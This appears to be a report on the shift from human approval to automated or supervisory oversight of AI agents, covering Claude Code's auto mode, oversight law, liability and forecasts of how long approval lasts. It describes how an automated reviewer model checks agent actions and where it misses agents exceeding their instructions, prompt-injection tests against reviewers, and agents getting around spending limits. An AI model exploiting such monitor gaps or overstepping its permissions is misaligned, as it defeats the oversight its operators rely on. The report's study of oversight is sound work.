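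Most real companies will fall somewhere in between. If a person has to approve everything an agent does, the number of people still limits output, much as in Tool World. If one person can supervise 50 agents, the limit is far higher, and agents make up 98% of the workforce. In Sytsma's simulations, the largest gains came when agents made up at least 90% of researchers. An economy could therefore get much of the benefit with human supervisors, but probably not if they had to approve every action.

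Sytsma also calculates that, to justify choosing Tool World anyway, its other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on how strongly people want to avoid risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a real chance of catastrophe. A government could reasonably decide that the bar had been met, but a single company that gave up agents would lose business to its rivals and receive only a tiny share of the added safety.

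## How far have AI assistants already given way to agents?

Agents have replaced assistants most in programming. In 2021, an AI coding assistant suggested the next line and the programmer chose whether to accept it. In late 2026, many programmers give an agent a task, leave it running, and look at the code when it finishes. For many users of Anthropic's Claude Code, approving each action is no longer the default, but people still decide what to build and review many of the results. Other office work has changed much less. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells agents and can see only how people use its own products.

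### From suggested lines to unattended work

The table gives an early, well-known example of each kind of coding assistant. The dates are for the first public release, which was often a preview.

| Date | Example | What the AI does | What the person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | Suggests the next few lines | Each suggestion |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Writes code in answer to a question | Whatever they copy into the program |
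| February 2025 | Claude Code | Edits files and runs commands | Each edit and command |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex agent | Completes a whole task on a remote computer | The finished change |
| March 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode | Works while an automated check reviews its actions | The task, and usually the finished change |

Over these five years, people came to judge the AI's work later in the process and in larger pieces. Programmers using the first version of Copilot judged a line or two at a time, while those using Codex judge a pull request, a set of proposed changes that may affect dozens of files and that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main program. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. The engineers no longer approve the agents' actions, but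 they can still reject the work.

In a June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But most programmers don't yet leave agents entirely alone. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani thinks they typically hand over a limited task with a clear goal and stay close enough to interrupt.

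The June study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026) states that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude handled about 80% of the execution. So programmers have handed over most of the execution but still make most of the decisions about what to do. These percentages weight every decision equally, though one bad choice during execution can matter more than several good ones in the plan.

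### Users dropped the prompts before Anthropic did

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and command. Users could turn these prompts off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows they did so more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

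Others kept the prompts but wrote rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule. Many rules were so broad that they removed most of the protection. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

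Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), made it available to all users in July. In August, auto mode replaced per-action approval as the default on several subscription plans, about 18 months after Claude Code's first release. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

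Auto mode stayed optional for large business customers at first, to give their administrators more time to review it. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How an automated reviewer replaces the person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system that replaced the user in approving Claude Code's actions. Some actions need no approval, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can easily undo a bad change. A second AI model checks the rest, including most commands and anything that contacts a website.

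The check has two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully and can still allow it. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

A user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code used to try out changes. If the agent tries to delete branches on the team's shared server, the reviewer blocks it because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

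In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 harmless ones, but adding the second stage reduced that to about 40. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had dangerously exceeded its instructions. With so few actions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

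Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but few people seem to do this. In the controlled test where paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Also asking a person to approve every action would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

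OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which passes approvals to a separate reviewing agent. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products with malicious instructions hidden in material the agents would read. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran without a reviewer, 19% of the attacks succeeded, and Auto-review cut this to about 6%. None of the 720 attacks on each Claude model succeeded in auto mode. Even without a reviewer, fewer than one in a thousand attacks on Claude models succeeded, so the test provides little evidence of how much their reviewer helped.

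### Are experienced users supervising or neglecting the agent?

Experienced users still seem to pay attention to what the agent does, even though they use automatic approval more. Anthropic found that they interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

New users who have to approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users who have turned the prompts off have to notice the problem and stop the agent. We'd expect automatic approval and interruptions to increase together if people were moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop designs.

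That reading is reasonable, but the figures are averages across many people, and those who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40 of 100 experienced users turn the prompts off and never check on the agent, while the other 60 interrupt it in 15% of turns. If they all use the agent equally, the group still has 40% automatic approval and a 9% interruption rate. Anthropic could test this by publishing the interruption rate for fully automatic sessions alone.

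Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how closely they watch. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but we can't tell whether they would have noticed a command that deleted the company's records.

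Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. In about a third of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for confirmation before acting. This keeps people involved in some important decisions, but only if the agent recognises them as important.

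Supervision gets harder as each person runs more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents, but other companies that adopt them heavily will probably face the same problem.

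### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a human expert needs for it, before an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. METR gives agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

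chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a human expert takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%), and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached nearly five hours. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take people at least eight hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated. The strongest agents of late 2026 are therefore probably beyond its range.

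An agent with a long horizon may still be too unreliable to work without checks. If *k* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to estimate, and the real curve may be steeper or flatter. Still, a company deciding whether to drop human approval usually needs to know how often the agent fails on ordinary work, and a 50% horizon doesn't measure that.

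METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the answers, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and on other people. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so it doesn't show how long agents run. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January, then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived. Because the growth was steady and did not jump when new models were released, Anthropic infers that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could already handle.

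Running time can understate or overstate autonomy. A faster model finishes the same task sooner, which looks like a loss of autonomy, and a stuck agent can run for an hour and achieve nothing. These figures also predate auto mode, which removed many of the prompts that used to end a turn.

### Do people delegate to AI or work with it?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automated and collaborative use. In automated use, the user hands over a task with little further input. In collaborative use, the user works through the task with Claude, checks their own work or learns something. The two have stayed close to equal on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In September, Anthropic (2025) reported that about half of the conversations there were automated, compared with 77% of business use through its API, which lets other companies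 build Claude into their own software. Collaborative use on Claude.ai was 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

Collaboration may have held steady in these figures partly because work that suits agents had moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Programmers were making that switch during the same months, and the conversations that remained on Claude.ai included more casual questions about sport or home repairs.

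Anthropic (2026) found that automated use of its API fell sharply between November and February, even though more coding had moved there. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows were classified. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task, so the November and February figures are hard to compare.

In June, Anthropic (2026) compared how much people delegate when they want the same thing from different products. Claude rated, from 1 to 5, how much the user left it to decide in each conversation. Ratings were higher in Claude Code than in the chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. For a blog post, the median user went through 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

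The difference was smaller but remained when both products used the same model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. But people may choose Claude Code when they want to hand over a whole task, so the product's design may not explain the whole difference.

Experienced Claude Code users turn off approvals, but people who have used Claude.ai for at least six months delegate less than newer users and revise more with Claude. Their conversations are about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after controlling for task, model and country. Users seem to learn with experience which tasks benefit from discussion, although people who had poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months.

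The Economic Index can't show whether anyone checks Claude's output. If someone asks Claude to translate a contract, the conversation counts as automated even if a lawyer then checks every line.

### Have other kinds of work followed?

In Anthropic's February study, software accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This exaggerates programming's share of the agents in use, because a coding agent may take hundreds of small actions to finish one job. Still, other fields had clearly started using agents later.

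In the study, Claude classified 73% of the actions as having a person in the loop in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. The first figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. People also seem to be less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

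Agents already handle many routine customer service questions. Automated support with payments and bills is common in Anthropic's API data. So is software that researches potential customers and drafts sales emails, and its share at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Companies can easily start with such work because the questions repeat and most mistakes do little harm.

Financial uses grew just as quickly, but much of that growth was in advice. Anthropic's category includes software that watches markets, informs traders and proposes investments, so a person may still decide whether to buy. The February study also found agents that traded cryptocurrency with very little human direction, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

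Office software still relies heavily on copilots. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, the user decides whether to keep, change or discard the output. Weber also describes workflow tools that sort incoming messages or draft replies without anyone watching. Some of these stop for a person only when a decision is critical or the software's confidence is low, as in the exceptions design for refunds.

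Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than most. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. AT&T similarly saved much more from automatic switches once it had changed the work around them. Companies that have only added a copilot to their existing procedures may therefore have seen little of what agents can do.

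### When a copilot becomes an agent in name only

Software companies increasingly call their products agents, which makes it harder to tell how much has changed. Salesforce, for instance, renamed Einstein Copilot to Agentforce in 2024. If a supplier renames the refund copilot it sells to a shop an agent, but a clerk still has to approve every refund, the clerk's role hasn't changed.

Among the products Weber surveyed, those called agents usually had a new design, but the "copilot" label was less consistent. Of nine systems sold or described as copilots, five let users confirm or undo actions, two did not, and the sources were unclear about the other two.

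A product can also change a great deal under the same name. GitHub Copilot began by suggesting lines of code, and since 2025 it has included an agent that can take on a task and return a pull request. Counting products called "copilot" would have missed this change. Forecasters can learn more from what the software can do before a person has to respond, and from its default settings, since many users never change them. In August 2026, for example, Claude Code stopped asking many of its new users to approve each action, but its name stayed the same.

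## Which rules, liabilities and customers keep a person in place?

Anthropic could drop human approval in Claude Code by changing a default setting. A bank that scores loan applications has less freedom, because a law, a court or its customers may require a person to be involved. Such requirements can keep people in a process after an agent has become cheaper and more accurate. But most of them require only that somebody be able to step in or answer for the result, rather than approve each action.

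### What EU law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The rule would not normally cover a shop's refund assistant.

The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column applies the list to software that scores loan applications.

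| The overseer must be able to | At a bank, for example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | A loan officer knows that the developer tested it on few self-employed applicants |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training warns the officer against accepting every score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows which facts lowered a score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The officer can grant a loan that the software refused |
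| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | The officer can halt scoring and return to manual decisions |

Nothing in this list obliges the officer to approve each loan. A bank could let the software decide while the officer watches, so a human-on-the-loop design can comply. The article also sets no minimum time per decision and no minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch. An officer who knows about automation bias may still suffer from it. (A separate article requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.)

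The rules require a person to approve each action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, only 16% get past both. If each catches only 14%, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, 74% get past both. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate, although a false match can do the most harm in those uses.

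As of December 2026, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted one in July 2026. It will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

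The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the oversight duty by 16 months, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duty survived, but companies have had that extra time to build processes without it. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as one. Companies must now "support the development of" their staff's knowledge of AI, where they previously had to ensure it.

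### Human judgment in the use of weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though it is often described that way. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, then let the weapon select individual targets. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

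The directive controls autonomy mainly through approval of the design. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The requirement has large exceptions. For example, it doesn't cover supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the targets are objects such as missiles and not people.

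It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

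A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing and limit human judgment.

Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. A Senate committee tried to define the phrase in a June draft. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

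The same Senate draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). So US policy is moving towards many more autonomous weapons, with a commander who remains responsible for them. People may still approve each strike in particular units or operations, but the 2023 directive doesn't guarantee it.

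Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces have never normally required direct human control of their tools, and that such control can make accidents more likely. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 jet from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands must stay off the stick because the computer sets the angle more reliably. The flight manual's instruction is to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely, but the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. The example supports giving a computer control of a brief, predictable manoeuvre that engineers can test thousands of times, but choosing targets among people who are trying to deceive the weapon is much harder.

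### When may software make a diagnosis?

In 2018, the FDA authorised two AI systems that left very different roles for doctors. One of them, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

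The second system, made by Viz.ai, checks brain scans for signs of a major stroke and alerts a specialist if it finds any. The FDA limited it to notification, so a doctor still has to examine the scan and make the diagnosis.

IDx-DR was authorised even though it makes errors. In its main trial, it correctly identified about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who didn't. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it would refer 87 of them along with roughly 95 who don't need it, and miss 13. But the specialist corrects the unnecessary referrals, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for a later test to find many of the missed cases. The clinic uses an exceptions design, in which a person sees only the positive results.

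A mistake about a stroke can cause permanent harm within minutes, which probably explains part of the difference. The companies' choices also matter, because the FDA judges a device for the use its maker proposes. The two decisions show that US regulators will let software diagnose without a doctor when the task is narrow and somebody has tested the software in the clinics where it will be used. The FDA might also allow an autonomous stroke system if a company produced the evidence.

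### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

When an AI agent causes harm, the company that used it usually pays the damages, as Air Canada did after its chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist. A court can't order the agent itself to pay, because it has no money and isn't a legal person. The company may try to recover the money from the developer, but software contracts often cap what the developer owes.

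EU countries must apply new product liability rules to products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but a customer who was wrongly refused a refund has to rely on contract or consumer law.

Employers generally pay for their employees' mistakes at work, so a human reviewer doesn't automatically protect the company. A licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, is more useful because they may carry separate insurance, can lose their licence, and can sign documents that the law doesn't let a company sign alone. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. The lawyers couldn't blame the software because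 they had signed the filings.

Liability can make a reviewer worth paying even if the reviewer prevents very little harm. In the earlier example, each review cost $4 and prevented only 25 cents of harm. A company would drop that review unless having a person answerable for the decision were worth at least another $3.75, perhaps through cheaper insurance or permission to operate.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. This person is the easiest to accuse despite having little control over what happens, and blaming them protects the system and the company behind it.

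Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. Better operators might have realized sooner that the valve was open, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

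Blame is less clear-cut in the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a video and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

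Elish's argument is strongest when a company sets the reviewer's workload. If a shop gives a clerk nine seconds per refund and then disciplines the clerk for missing a fraudulent one, it is punishing the clerk for the result of its own time limit.

### Promises to keep people in control

Some companies and governments have made broader commitments to human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

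In the refund example, an assistant that lacks permission to pay more than £100 would have to leave a £150 claim unpaid and couldn't split it into two smaller payments. This restriction would make the shop's limit more reliable, but the shop could still raise or abolish it. There is no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's models would comply, because the company had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

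On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

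Neither commitment is binding, and both concern whether people can direct and stop AI systems in general. A company could honour them fully while its agents paid every refund without asking anyone, so their use of the word "control" is not evidence that per-action approval will last.

### Will customers pay for a person?

Customers often say they want a person. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in late 2023, and 64% said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a human. This is weak evidence of what people will pay for, since the survey didn't offer them a cheaper or faster service in exchange.

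A field experiment offers better evidence. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as skilled staff did. When the company told them at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. The chatbot's performance evidently wasn't the problem, so better AI alone might not have prevented the drop. Companies can't easily avoid the problem by staying silent, because the AI Act requires them to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people have since become much more used to talking to AI.

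People sometimes prefer dealing with a machine to dealing with a person. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Of those who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose an AI voice agent over a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI also received more job offers than those interviewed by a person, although human recruiters made the final decisions in both groups. An applicant may find an AI interview less intimidating or easier to schedule but still want a person to make the hiring decision.

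Passengers have even paid extra for a car without a driver. Obi, an app that compares taxi fares, found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 in spring 2025, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Novelty and newer cars probably explain some of the difference.

Customer preference protects some human work but doesn't prevent automation in general. It is probably strongest where people want sympathy or the chance to argue their case. Few customers will see an approval step inside a company, so they have little reason to pay for it. A shop could satisfy most customers by letting an AI agent handle refunds and giving anyone who objects a quick way to reach a clerk.

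### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found that they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide. He also argues that the policies cause harm of their own, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the person who oversees it.

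Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a person whose involvement has no demonstrated effect. They want anyone who hears the phrase to ask what the person changes and what the evidence is. They make a short argument and do not study how often companies do this.

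The law can reward humanwashing. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", which gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. Wilson and colleagues also point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would not have covered systems in which a human played a role. Courts can close some of these gaps. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even if the lender makes the final choice.

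US health insurance is an extreme example of nominal human review. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payments for routine tests.

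Defenders of oversight rules can reply that even a weak duty is useful. A company that must appoint an overseer and build a stop button can halt the system when it goes wrong, whereas one that has dismissed its staff and removed the controls may take weeks to recover. The duty also gives courts and journalists a basis for investigation. ProPublica could expose the 1.2-second reviews only because doctors had signed the rejections and a rule already required them to review each one.

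This reply's point about stopping the system is convincing when harm builds up over time. An overseer who notices that an agent has begun refusing every claim from one region can prevent thousands of further mistakes, even after missing the first. The point is less convincing for a single irreversible action, such as a missile strike. The point about responsibility is weaker, because the person whose name is on the decision may be the one in Elish's crumple zone. Responsibility does more good when it falls on whoever sets the workload and chooses the system.

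Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm with human oversight, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the oversight works. It could test the oversight by planting errors for reviewers to catch. Agencies could no longer cite an untested reviewer as a safeguard, so some would have to improve their reviewers and others would have to give up the algorithm.

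### How barriers have given way before

Governments have often relaxed these rules by moving the person to a later stage. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can make most significant decisions about people automatically, as long as they tell those affected and let them challenge the result and have a person review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A bank's loan officer could stop approving applications and deal only with complaints. This saves the bank a lot of work, but anyone who doesn't realise that the decision was wrong won't get a review.

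Regulators have also allowed less human involvement when evidence supported it, as the FDA did with IDx-DR and US aviation authorities did with two-person cockpits. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic's software renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the software could continue without them. If they found no errors in 250, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That limit may be low enough for a repeat prescription that a pharmacist will also see, but not for a drug that is dangerous when the dose is slightly wrong.

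Liability can stop being a reason to keep a person in place once an insurer agrees to cover the machine. The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for its diagnoses, and Doctronic arranged similar cover for its software. A clinic then no longer needs a doctor to accept liability. Insurers will want records of past errors before they set a price, which favours companies that have already run an agent under human approval for some time.

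Customers have usually become less resistant to automation as they got used to it. Lift passengers accepted push buttons once owners installed alarms and telephones, and the sales experiment might well turn out differently today.

Legislators can also strengthen the rules that keep a person in place. A California law passed in 2024 allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever an insurer's software recommends. Insurers may still approve care automatically. A shop could adopt the same rule by letting its assistant pay refunds but not refuse them. The clerk would then review only the proposed refusals, which customers are likely to resent.

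## Which work will keep human approval, and for how long?

How long people keep approving an AI system's actions probably depends on whether they can check the results easily and whether they can undo mistakes. Some software engineers already use these questions to decide how much to delegate to agents. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide from the software company PostHog, uses them to sort tasks into four levels of autonomy. Osmani similarly asks what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification would justify it.

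Whether a human check pays for itself depends partly on how easily a company can undo errors and how easily it can check the work. An error that is easy to undo costs less, so a human check saves less. Easy checking makes a human reviewer cheaper, but it often lets a program do the reviewing for even less.

### Four kinds of work

Some work is hard to check and hard to undo, such as PostHog's change to its feature flags, which switch parts of a product on or off for particular customers. The old code relied on an assumption that no text search could find, and a mistake would have affected customers' live products. The programmer in charge made the core change by hand and gave agents only the safer parts, such as translating the new logic into other programming languages.

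Other work is hard to check but easy to undo. One of Yoon's examples is rewriting a few lines of code to make them easier to read. No test can measure readability well, but a bad draft only means trying again.

Work can also be easy to check but hard to undo. When an agent rewrote the program that interprets PostHog's database queries, the programmer barely read the code, because another program could check its output. But every query at the company depends on the rewritten program, so PostHog ran the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect customers, then switched over in stages.

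Finally, some work is easy to check and undo. Osmani gives the example of telling an agent to make a web page usable in under a second. The agent can measure the time itself, and a programmer can restore the old page if something breaks. Yoon thinks few tasks have reached this level so far, and that most of those are small.

The same questions apply outside programming. A doctor's choice of treatment is often hard to check and hard to undo. An advertising slogan is hard to judge but easy to replace. A payment to a supplier is easy to check against the order but hard to recover. Sorting incoming email into folders is easy to check and to undo.

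The right level of autonomy depends partly on how good the model is, because a better model can also check work that previously needed a person. Yoon overstates the case by saying that model quality has nothing to do with it, and assumes that models can do this checking when giving advice on using them as judges.

### How likely is approval to last?

The figures below are this report's own estimates of the chance that human approval of each action will still be usual in the United States and Europe at the end of 2028 and of 2031. An action is the step at which work takes effect, such as paying a refund or adding code to the main program. Approval is usual if a person approves most such steps beforehand at most organisations that use AI for that kind of work. The estimates include approval that is only nominal and exclude military uses.

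The calculation is:

chance = L + (1 − L) × 0.5^(t / h)

Here *t* is the number of years after the end of 2026, and *h* is a half-life, the number of years after which approval would have a 50% chance of surviving if no law protected it. *L* is the chance that a law or a required professional signature keeps approval in place even if companies would rather drop it.

Lift operators and flight engineers mostly stayed for about 20 years after machines could do their work, and many telephone operators stayed longer. A starting estimate based on these cases is that human approval has a half-life of 20 years where no law protects it. It would then have a 93% chance of lasting to the end of 2028 and an 84% chance to the end of 2031.

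That rate is too slow for software, which companies can replace without rebuilding a lift shaft or waiting for an aircraft to wear out. AI models also improve every few months. One forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects predictions about US jobs, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, even though their technology was almost obsolete. Claude Code asked users to approve its actions by default for only about 18 months. The estimates therefore use half-lives of one to six years.

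Legal duties raise the estimates only a little, because most oversight rules require a person to be able to step in, not to approve each action.

| Kind of work | Half-life | L | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | Likeliest ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to check, hard to undo | 6 years | 25% | 85% | 65% | Nominal approval |
| Easy to check, hard to undo | 3 years | 10% | 65% | 40% | Supervision of many systems |
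| Hard to check, easy to undo | 2.5 years | 0% | 55% | 25% | Supervision of many systems |
| Easy to check, easy to undo | 1 year | 0% | 25% | 5% | Removal |

The results are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

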